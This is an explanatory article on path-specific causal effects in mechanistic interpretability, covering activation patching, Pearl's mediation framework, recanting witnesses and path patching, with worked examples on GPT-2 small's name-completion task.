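# Path-Specific Causal Effects in Neural Networks: Finding the Internal Routes That Produce a Behaviour

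## What does it mean to locate a behaviour inside a network?

A path-specific causal effect is a measure of how much a neural network's output depends on signals that travel along one chosen route through the network. Measuring these effects is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of numbers. Nobody writes down how the trained network will solve a task, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

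In the basic experiment, a researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some of the internal activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. The hard parts are choosing the inputs, choosing which activations to copy, and interpreting the result.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

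Inside the model each token begins as a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Layers of components then add to that vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards and still a common test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Every component adds its output to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each token position has its own sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give an equation for its state after layer ℓ that amounts to

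x(ℓ) = x(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where x(0) is the starting vector and each attention term is the sum of that layer's heads. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component reads it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into the logits for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the residual stream at the receiving position, and a key and a value from the stream at that position and each earlier one. It scores the query against each key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head attends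 to, and the values determine what information it moves. An MLP layer applies the same nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

Since every component reads the whole running sum, its input contains the output of every component before it. This makes the transformer a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. A single head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 396 edges to the query, key and value inputs of 132 later heads, plus one edge to each of the 12 MLP layers and one to the logits. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output, and a circuit is a subgraph of components and edges that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour.

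### Stating a behaviour precisely

To find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, researchers need to state exactly what the behaviour is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that discovering a mechanism typically begins with describing the phenomenon to be explained, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a mechanistic explanation holds only relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. In practice, researchers define the behaviour by fixing a dataset, a pair of matched inputs and a metric.

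The best-known case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary", the person who receives the drink. They generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also gave probability to words other than the two names, which the logit difference leaves out.

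The corrupted input, the second of the pair, should remove the behaviour and change as little else as possible. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second mention of the giver with the other name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One word changes, the length stays the same, and the right answer becomes "John". The clean and corrupted inputs share the same language, grammar and two candidate names, so any difference between the two runs comes from who does the giving.

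A different corruption would pick out different parts. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the sentence, which leaves no right answer and removes the cue of repetition that the one-word swap preserves. An older method adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. When Zhang and Nanda tested it on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the effects of patching MLP layers peaked two to five times higher under noise than under word replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend word replacement.

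The choice of metric also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a word's logit may raise that word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference avoids this distortion, but it increases both when the logit for "Mary" rises and when the logit for "John" falls, so an intervention that only damages the corrupted run can look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem.

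### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. It works in two directions.

In denoising, the researcher first runs the model on the clean sentence and saves the activations. A run on the corrupted sentence supplies the baseline. The researcher then runs the corrupted sentence again, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, substitutes the output that this head had in the clean run. Everything after that point proceeds as usual from the altered stream. Zhang and Nanda put the result on a scale:

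score = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose it is +3 on the clean sentence and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that brings it to 0 scores 0.5, and a full return to +3 scores 1. A high score means that the clean value of this one component is enough to bring "Mary" back while everything before and beside it stays corrupted. Repeating the procedure for all 144 heads gives a map of the model.

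In noising, the researcher instead runs the model on the clean sentence and replaces the head's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head's clean output was necessary for the behaviour. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for ranking components.

Noising and denoising often give different results, and Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why. Suppose component C is active only if both A and B are. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either one does no harm, because the other still works. A null result is therefore ambiguous. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching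 to non-specialists, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. That would be wrong in the first circuit, where denoising A alone changes nothing even though A carries half of what C needs.

A strong denoising result also needs careful interpretation when the component is late in the network, because its clean activation already reflects the effects of every earlier component that fed into it. Patching the entire residual stream at the last position after the final layer would restore "Mary" perfectly, but it wouldn't show where the network computed that answer.

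Ablation is a cruder method than patching. It removes a component's contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a typical non-zero level, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, warns that zeros push activations outside their normal range. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference dataset, which removes information that varies across that dataset but keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another input, which is the same as noising when that input is a matched corrupted one.

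For much of the 2010s, researchers relied on correlational tools, such as small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. These tools could not show that the network used the property. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date the first experiments that altered internal activations to 2017 and 2018, and credit a 2020 study of gender bias with making the approach popular.

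In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed a framework from statistics that separates the direct effect of a cause from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. They treated neurons and attention heads as the mediators. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. Changing "nurse" to "man" reverses the preference, with "she" at 2.4% and "he" at 31.5%. To test a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the value it takes when the word is "man". Each comparison is exact because the same network can run under both conditions, whereas medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

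They tested attention heads on a different set of sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads selected came from layers 4 and 5. In an untrained copy of the model, the effect was not concentrated in this way. For neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. So even within one study of one bias, the location depended on the kind of component and the kind of sentence.

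### Locating is not yet explaining

A map of effects shows which parts matter on the chosen inputs, but not what those parts compute. If noising a head lowers the logit difference, the head might be copying the name "Mary", suppressing "John", or signalling that some name has occurred twice. Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to tell such roles apart. They examined which words the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer attended to, then used the weights to test whether those heads would copy any name they attended to.

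*From Approximation to Emergence* defines a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies particular components, shows how they fit together into a circuit, predicts what happens on new examples, and survives interventions. Patching identifies components and partly tests whether the explanation survives interventions, but it does not meet the other two requirements.

Even a successful patch can mislead about how a network computes its output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch produced the expected output through components that are dormant when the model runs normally, so the unmodified network reaches its answer by other means. Locating a behaviour is also different from controlling it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes methods for steering a model separately from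 methods for localising its behaviour, and Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally validated mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

### One component, many routes

The graph also limits what patching a component can show. When a researcher replaces a head's output, the new value affects everything downstream, and the metric measures only the combined result.

A head that writes to the last position of the example sentence, at the word "to", can affect the answer by several routes. Its output can go straight down the residual stream to the logits and directly raise the score of "Mary". It can also enter the query of a later head and change where that head attends. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe this route in GPT-2 medium, where some heads turn the attention of later heads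 away from the repeated name, so that those later heads copy the other name. Or the output can enter a later MLP layer, which transforms it and adds the result to the stream. A head that writes at an earlier position, such as the second "John", has no direct route to the answer, because later heads must first carry its output to the last position.

A single score for a component cannot show which routes carry its effect. Suppose noising a head lowers the logit difference by 2. The direct route might account for the whole drop. Or, if the effects of separate routes added up, the direct route might account for a drop of 3, while a later head that responds to the change restores 1. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar pair of structures. In one, A influences the output only through B. In the other, A influences the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or cancels it. Patching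 whole components gives the same results for both structures.

Zhang and Nanda ran into this problem when they tried to recover the known circuit for the sentence task by patching one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the recipient's name to the output. A looser threshold might have caught more. They concluded that finding the full circuit takes extensive manual inspection and also path patching. Path patching changes a component's output only along chosen edges, so it measures a path-specific effect, which is the part of the change in output that selected paths transmit.

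## What is a path-specific effect?

The theory behind these measurements comes from statistics and philosophy. Its standard example, described by the philosopher Hesslow in 1976, is a contraceptive pill that can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely, so it raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* discusses a version in which the harmful route runs through a chemical that the pill produces in the blood. If the two effects cancel, women on the pill get thrombosis as often as other women do, and a comparison of the two groups shows no effect.

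Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives a practical reason to separate the routes. How much the pill protects by preventing pregnancy depends on how likely a woman is to become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other factors. The direct effect on the blood is a stable biological relationship, so an estimate from one society should hold in another.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

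Let X be 1 if a woman takes the pill and 0 if she does not. M records whether she becomes pregnant, and Y whether she gets thrombosis. Y(1) is the value Y would take if someone set X to 1, M(1) is the value M would take, and Y(1, m) is the value of Y with X set to 1 and M set to m. E stands for the average over a population. With 0 as the reference value, the total effect is

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

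which an ordinary randomised trial measures. The controlled direct effect compares the same two conditions while holding the mediator at one chosen value for everybody:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

Its drawback is that each choice of m can give a different answer. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. If a doctor holds the aspirin at zero, the treatment does nothing. At a normal dose it works. The natural direct effect settles the choice by giving each person the value of the mediator that they would have had under the reference condition:

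NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

For the aspirin patient this is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without treatment. For the pill, it is the change in risk if every woman took the pill but whether she became pregnant was the same as it would have been without the pill.

An indirect effect needs a different approach. Holding pregnancy constant blocks the route through pregnancy and leaves the direct one open. To do the reverse, a researcher would have to block the direct route, and the model has no variable on that route to hold. Adding the blood chemical to the model would help only if the pill had no further routes that the model left out. Pearl instead keeps X at its reference value and moves the mediator:

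PIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

Here nobody takes the pill, so nothing passes along the direct route, but each woman has the pregnancy status she would have had on the pill. As Weinberger notes, a researcher can define and measure this effect without knowing that the blood chemical exists.

The names are a nuisance. Pearl called this last quantity the natural indirect effect. Robins and Greenland, who had worked out much of the idea in 1992, called it the pure indirect effect, and so does the epidemiologist VanderWeele, who reserves "natural indirect effect" for a comparison made with the pill taken:

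NIE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

From here on, both terms have VanderWeele's meanings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same meanings and show that denoising a component measures its pure indirect effect, while noising it measures its natural indirect effect. The two effects differ by the interaction, which *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) contrasts with pure mediation.

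### Selecting edges

When there are several mediators, the terms "direct" and "indirect" cannot distinguish all the routes. In another of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin alters how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it did not cause headaches. Setting headaches to zero for everyone would give the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for reasons unrelated to the drug. The manufacturer plans to remove only the link from the drug to headaches. Pearl therefore defined path-specific effects by switching off links and leaving the variables free to vary.

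Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, take over this definition. The researcher first selects some of the edges in the causal graph. Each variable is a function of its parents, the variables with edges into it. Along an unselected edge, a variable receives the value its parent would have had under the reference input. Along a selected edge, it receives whatever value its parent takes in this modified model. So if V = f(P, Q), and only the edge from P is selected, the equation becomes

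V = f(P, Q(0))

The function f stays the same and only one of its inputs changes. The path-specific effect is then the total effect of X on Y in the modified model.

*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2023) compares interventions on edges to audit studies of discrimination. In one type of audit study, researchers send out job applications and randomly vary the name on the résumé, which suggests the applicant's race. This changes the information that reaches the employer but not the applicant's race.

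A linear example with two mediators shows the arithmetic. X might be the choice between two prompts, Z the output of an early attention head, M the output of a later one, and Y the logit difference:

Z = 1 + 2X

M = 3Z + X

Y = 10 + 4X − 5Z + M

At X = 0 these give Z = 1, M = 3 and Y = 8. At X = 1 they give Z = 3, M = 10 and Y = 9, so the total effect is 1. Four paths run from X to Y, and each path's effect is the product of its coefficients.

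| Path | Product of coefficients | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 4 | 4 |
| X → Z → Y | 2 × (−5) | −10 |
| X → M → Y | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| X → Z → M → Y | 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 |
| All four | | 1 |

The definition by edges gives the same numbers. For the longest path, Z takes its new value of 3. M receives Z = 3 and the reference value X = 0, so M = 9. Y receives M = 9 and the reference values X = 0 and Z = 1, so Y = 10 − 5 + 9 = 14, an increase of 6 over 8. M was 10 in the full run at X = 1, and the difference of 1 came from the edge X → M, which is not on the selected path. Copying M's value from the full run would have measured two paths together.

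We can't tell from the total effect of 1 that the two paths through Z have effects of −10 and 6. Patching Z as a whole would give their sum, −4, from which we still couldn't tell that Z raises Y through M.

Selecting edges selects every path those edges form. The edges of a single path form only that path, but if two paths cross at a component, selecting their edges also selects two more paths. Each follows one of the original paths up to the component and the other after it.

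### How path effects relate to the net effect

Before Pearl's definitions, philosophers struggled to explain how one pill could have two opposite effects. Some pointed to differences between groups of women, as if the pill worked by one route in some and by the other in the rest. Eells, a leading theorist of probabilistic causation, rejected such proposals and denied that the pill was causally relevant in two ways within any one population. Weinberger argues that both sides took the wrong approach, because path-specific effects compare what would happen to the same woman under different conditions. The net effect is therefore not an average over women who respond by different routes.

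In a linear model, the net effect is the sum of the path effects, but in other models it may not be. Suppose Pearl's patient recovers only with both the treatment and aspirin, and recovery is scored as 1 and no recovery as 0. The total effect of treatment is 1, but the natural direct effect is 0 because the treatment fails without aspirin, and the pure indirect effect is 0 because aspirin fails without the treatment. The sum can also exceed the total effect. If either route would be enough for recovery, each has an effect of 1, and adding them counts the same recovery twice.

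Weinberger gives two sums that always equal the total effect. The first adds the natural direct effect to the natural indirect effect, which measures the indirect route with the treatment in place. The second adds the pure indirect effect to a direct effect that holds the mediator at its treated value. For the aspirin patient, both sums are 0 + 1, but the 1 is the indirect effect in the first and the direct effect in the second.

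Weinberger calls the two kinds of effect sufficient and necessary. A woman who does not take the pill may wonder how it would change her risk if it didn't affect her chance of pregnancy, which is the sufficient direct effect. A woman who does take it may want to know the necessary direct effect, which is how her risk would have differed without the pill if her chance of pregnancy had stayed the same.

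The same issue arises with four paths. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, start with every path carrying the new value and switch the paths to the reference value one at a time, beginning with the direct path. They count each change in the outcome as the effect of the path just switched. These effects must add up to the total only because each is measured with the earlier paths already switched. In a nonlinear model, switching the paths in a different order can give different effects.

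For this reason, Weinberger considers it misleading to treat path effects as shares of the total effect. A path effect is better understood as the result a particular change would have if only that path transmitted it. The two readings coincide in linear models, which may be why the idea of shares is tempting.

### The recanting witness

A path-specific effect can be defined even when it can't be measured. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data and the assumed causal graph determine its value. Avin and colleagues show that many path-specific effects are not identifiable, and they illustrate this with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their graph, AZT affects survival directly. It can also cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which they treat with painkillers. The pneumonia, the antibiotics and the painkillers also affect survival.

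Suppose a researcher suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly. The researcher could ask how AZT would affect survival if the patient's antibiotic treatment were what it would have been without AZT. In the graph, this means blocking the edge from antibiotics to survival and leaving the others open. Pneumonia then has an open direct route to survival and a blocked route through antibiotics. It must take its value with AZT on the open route and its value without AZT on the blocked one. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

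Researchers could not work out this effect even if they ran a randomised experiment on every variable in the graph. The proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment. In the AZT case, the models correspond to two populations. In the first, a third of patients would get pneumonia only without AZT, and two thirds only with it. In the second, a third would never get pneumonia, a third would get it only with AZT, and a third would get it either way. In both populations, a trial would find pneumonia in one third of patients without AZT and two thirds of patients with it.

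Blocking the edge gives each patient the pneumonia they would have with AZT and the antibiotics they would take without it. If patients take antibiotics exactly when they have pneumonia, this leaves two thirds of the first population with untreated pneumonia, but only one third of the second. Survival could therefore differ between the two populations, but researchers would have to observe the same patient both with and without AZT to find out which one they were studying.

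Blocking the edge from painkillers to survival avoids this problem. In this graph, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so blocking that edge has the same result as blocking the edge from AZT to headaches, and no variable needs two values at once. Avin and colleagues prove more generally that when no hidden causes link the variables, experiments can identify a path-specific effect if and only if the graph contains no recanting witness for it. Every identifiable effect then reduces to one that blocks only edges leaving the treatment. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) builds on this fact by expanding the graph at the treatment's outgoing edges, which turns these effects into ordinary interventions.

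In the numerical example's graph, Z is a recanting witness for both paths that pass through it. Le and colleagues point out that we can still identify the sum of those two effects from data, but generally not each effect separately. Linear models are an exception, which is why the table could list the two effects separately.

Statisticians have looked for substitutes. An earlier approach used random draws of the mediator, but Díaz notes that it can give a nonzero effect even when the treatment affects no one through the mediator. Díaz instead replaces the recanting witness on one of its routes with a random draw from its distribution, called a recanting twin. The resulting effects are identifiable and are zero when the path does nothing, but they do not always match the original effects well. When Le and colleagues simulated nonlinear cases in which a path could help some individuals and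 harm others, the twin and original effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases and in the ranking of paths in 15% to 56%. These rates depended heavily on the correlation between a person's values of the witness with and without treatment, which no study of patients can observe.

### Why a network escapes the problem

Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, attributed the difficulty to the need to test the same people twice. But a researcher can test a trained network twice, by running it on both the clean and the corrupted sentence and saving every activation.

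The researcher then has both values of a recanting witness. If a head has a selected edge to the logits and a blocked edge to a later head, the researcher can do a third run that passes the head's new value to the logits and its reference value to the later head. This procedure gives the effect for a single pair of prompts, whereas medical researchers can at best estimate an average effect over a population.

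Recanting witnesses are everywhere in a transformer because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe, the residual stream carries information from earlier components around every mediator. They therefore suspect that a patching score does not isolate one component's contribution. Their suspicion is justified, although the effects can still be identified. A researcher can always compute every term in their analysis of a single component from four forward passes, one on each prompt and two with the component patched. The resulting score is hard to interpret when its value depends on the other routes.

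### Which reference, and what the number means

A prompt has no obvious reference condition, unlike the pill, which can be compared with not taking it. The choice of reference affects which components look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their noising effects on the Mary and John task, using two references. When the reference used three unrelated names, one of the heads that help to detect the repeated name came second. When it exchanged the names, which keeps the repetition, that head and three others of its type would all fall outside the top 26. Neither ranking is wrong, because a path-specific effect is always the effect of a particular change.

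Reversing the change, as when switching from noising to denoising, can also alter the result. Weinberger describes the reference values as defaults, but takes no position on whether a default reflects something about causation itself or is only a practical choice. For prompts it looks like a practical choice, because nothing in the network makes one of the two prompts the normal one.

The mixed run combines activations from two prompts, so it may not match what the network does on any single prompt. Weinberger's defence of path-specific effects in people also applies here. The intervention changes only which value of the treatment each path transmits. It preserves the equations that govern the system, so the result still concerns the same system. Patching likewise leaves the weights unchanged. But Weinberger says that these effects describe causal tendencies, not what caused the outcome on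 a particular occasion. An effect of 6 along X → Z → M → Y means that the chain would raise Y by 6 if it alone transmitted the change. Whether the chain was responsible for the output of one ordinary run is a separate question, closer to the one that the philosopher Hitchcock addressed with the idea of an active route.

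## How is the effect of a path measured in a trained network?

Every component in a transformer reads the whole residual stream, so there is no separate connection between two heads that a researcher could cut. To change what one later component receives from an earlier head while the others still receive the old value, a researcher has to run the network several times and combine saved activations. Wang and colleagues developed a method for this on the Mary and John task and named it path patching.

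### From a sender to a receiver

They choose a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head. It can also be the final state of the residual stream, if they want the sender's direct effect on the logits. Suppose the sender is a head in layer 7 and the receiver is the query of a head in layer 9. The measurement takes four forward passes:

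1. Run the network on the clean sentence and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence, here one with three unrelated names, and save every activation.
3. Run the clean sentence again, but give the sender its output from pass 2 and freeze every other head at its output from pass 1. Let the MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute. Record the query that the receiver would now compute.
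4. Run the clean sentence once more, changing only the receiver's query, which takes the value recorded in pass 3. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The effect of the route is the change in logit difference between pass 1 and pass 4. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 sentence pairs.

The freezing in pass 3 is needed because the heads in layer 8 also read the sender's output. Without it, a change in the sender's output would change their outputs, which the receiver also reads. Freezing them removes every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Routes through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8 stay open, so a "direct" effect can include effects that pass through those MLPs. Merullo and colleagues kept the same rule when they repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium. Layer normalisation is not frozen either, so a change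 in the sender's output can slightly rescale everything else that the receiver reads.

Pass 4 freezes nothing, so the new query changes where the receiver attends, the receiver's output changes, and all the later components respond. The result is therefore a path-specific effect for a large set of paths that share the link from sender to receiver. The set contains every path that goes from the sender to the receiver without passing through another head and then continues to the logits by any route.

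Wang and colleagues traced a circuit by repeating the procedure backwards through the network. They first tested which heads directly affect the logits. Then they made the queries of the most important heads the new receivers, looked for the heads that affect those queries, and continued this way towards the input.

### What changes without freezing

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of path patching with three sets of variables: senders, receivers and frozen variables. The frozen set contains all the other heads in Wang and colleagues' version and is empty in simpler experiments.

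In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied which heads pass information to each other when a model writes out a chain of deductions and has to choose the next premise or rule. They ran the clean prompt with the sending head's corrupted output and let everything downstream respond. They then put only the receiving head's altered output into a second clean run. The resulting score includes the effect of every route from sender to receiver, whether or not it passes through other heads.

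Such a score can't show that two heads communicate directly. If head S influences head B, and B influences head R, then S gets a nonzero score for its effect on R even if R takes nothing directly from S. Freezing B would make that score zero. A direct connection can also go undetected. Suppose R adds together the outputs of S and B, and B copies S with the sign reversed. The two routes then cancel, so S appears to have no effect on R unless B is frozen.

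Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and say that readers should treat the arrows in their diagrams as causal dependencies that may not be direct links. They also point out that the receiver's own influence on the output limits the score. A strong link into a head with little influence on the output will therefore rank low.

"Path patching" now refers to several procedures. Barez and colleagues use it for replacing the value on a single edge, which is what Wang and colleagues' procedure would do if it also froze the MLPs. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes freezing every component off the tested path. Two studies can therefore correctly report different path-patching scores for the same pair of heads.

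### A separate input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths from input to output. They explain it with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do:

A = f0(x) + x

G(x) = f1(A) + A

Written out in full, this is

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

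The input x appears four times because four paths run from the input to the output, and each appearance belongs to one of them. To treat the paths separately, the researcher redraws the graph. Wherever a node's output goes to more than one place, the researcher copies that node and everything upstream of it, so that each destination has its own copy. Here A feeds both f1 and the output, so it needs two copies. Within each copy, x feeds both f0 and the sum, so x needs two copies as well. The result is a tree with four inputs:

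f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

If all four inputs are equal, the tree computes exactly what the original network computes, but the researcher can change the input to one path without affecting the other three.

For example, let f0(x) = 2x and f1(u) = max(0, u − 4), so f1 outputs 0 unless its input exceeds 4. Let the reference input be 1 and the counterfactual input be 3. On the reference input, A is 3, f1 outputs 0, and G is 3. On the counterfactual input, A is 9, f1 outputs 5, and G is 14, so the total effect is 14 − 3 = 11.

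| Path that receives the counterfactual | Calculation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → f0 → A → f1 → output | f1(6 + 1) + 2 + 1 | 6 | 3 |
| x → A → f1 → output | f1(2 + 3) + 2 + 1 | 4 | 1 |
| x → f0 → A → output | f1(2 + 1) + 6 + 1 | 7 | 4 |
| x → A → output | f1(2 + 1) + 2 + 3 | 5 | 2 |
| All four | f1(6 + 3) + 6 + 3 | 14 | 11 |

The four separate changes add up to 10, one less than the total effect, because changing both of f1's inputs together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each one alone.

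The set of paths also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Splitting an attention layer into heads gives more paths than treating it as a single node, and splitting the input by token position adds still more. All these graphs compute the same function, but the finer ones let a researcher make more specific claims.

### Scoring a claim about paths

Wang and colleagues change a path that may matter and look for a large effect on the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead choose a set of paths they think are important, keep the reference input on those paths, and give all the others the counterfactual input. If the chosen paths are the ones that matter, the output should stay the same.

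Let r be the reference input, c the counterfactual input, and G*(r, c) the output of the copied graph with this mixture of inputs. A function δ measures how far apart two outputs are. It could be the absolute difference between two numbers, or the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average unexplained effect is

AUE = average of δ[G(r), G*(r, c)]

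over many pairs of inputs. To put it on a scale, the researcher divides it by the average total effect, which is the change when every path receives the counterfactual:

ATE = average of δ[G(r), G(c)]

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

Suppose a researcher claims that only the two paths around f1 matter in the example. Both paths through f1 then receive the counterfactual. The output is f1(9) + 3 = 8, which differs from the reference output by 5, so the claim explains 1 − 5/11, or 55%, of the effect on this one pair of inputs. A narrower claim, that only x → A → f1 → output is unimportant, leaves an effect of 1 unexplained and so explains 91%.

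The proportion explained can fall below zero. In the previous section's linear example, the total effect was 1, but one path had an effect of −10. A researcher who left out that path as unimportant and kept the other three would get 1 − 10/1, or −900%. So the proportion measures how well the reduced network matches the full one, and doesn't divide the behaviour into shares.

This construction matches Pearl's definition. The paths the researcher calls important stay at the reference, so they correspond to Pearl's unselected paths, and the unimportant ones correspond to the selected paths. G*(r, c) is then the output of Pearl's modified model, and subtracting G(r) gives the path-specific effect. The copies also handle recanting witnesses. In the first row of the table, the copy of A that feeds f1 equals 7, while the copy that feeds the output directly equals 3.

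### Choosing the counterfactual

When several paths are unimportant, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give them all the same counterfactual input instead of drawing a new one for each path. They offer several reasons for this. For example, if three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages their outputs, a single counterfactual input produces an average that the network would produce on a real input. With three different inputs, the average may be a value the network never produces, and later components may behave abnormally when they receive it.

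Using one counterfactual also lets the effects of paths cancel. If f0(x) were roughly −x on the tested inputs, then x → f0 → A and x → A would each have a large effect alone but almost none together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would call such a pair unimportant, as long as the claim covers only those inputs. Using one counterfactual saves computation too, because the software can compute each counterfactual activation once and reuse it.

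The choice of counterfactual input determines what the test measures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", with N a number from 0 to 100, and looked for the heads that use the particular value of N. The model's next token was a number 88.1% of the time. This rate fell to 82.5% when they added noise to the number as seen by one head in layer 5, and to 83.9% when they did the same for a head in layer 6. When they instead gave those heads the number from a different prompt, the rates were 88.0% and 88.3%. They suspect that both heads help detect that the text before the hyphen is a number. If so, noise disrupts this detection but a different number does not, so a search for heads that use the value of N can leave them out.

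Researchers also have to choose carefully which output to measure and what to divide the effect by. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often include the loss (the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability) in the graph, so they don't have to explain how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. But if the model is usually right and confident, replacing the whole input makes the loss very large, and dividing by this total effect can give even a poor hypothesis a score close to 100%. In such cases, they suggest dividing by the loss from a uniform guess instead.

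Averaging the loss before comparing the two networks can make a reduced network look perfect even when it does better on some examples and worse on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' test of their full circuit has this weakness because it compares average logit differences.

### Why edges are not enough

Most methods for finding circuits score edges, because there are far fewer edges than paths. But some claims about paths can't be expressed in terms of edges, even in the two-layer network. There, A has edges coming in from x and f0 and going out to f1 and the output, which make four paths through A.

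Suppose the researcher wants to keep the long path x → f0 → A → f1 → output at the reference and give the other three the counterfactual. Choosing edges can't do this, because the other three paths together use all four edges that touch A. Leaving out either f0 → A or A → f1 to exclude the long path would also exclude one of the others. Four paths can form 16 different sets, counting the empty one, and choosing edges can select only ten of them. It can't select any set of three paths, or either of the two pairs whose paths share no edge at A. With copied inputs, the researcher can set x3 to 1 and the other inputs to 3, which gives an output of f1(2 + 3) + 6 + 3 = 10.

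The same overlap affects the scores of single edges. Patching the edge from f0 to A changes the output by 7, which is the sum of two path effects, 3 and 4. In a real transformer, thousands of paths or more may share an edge.

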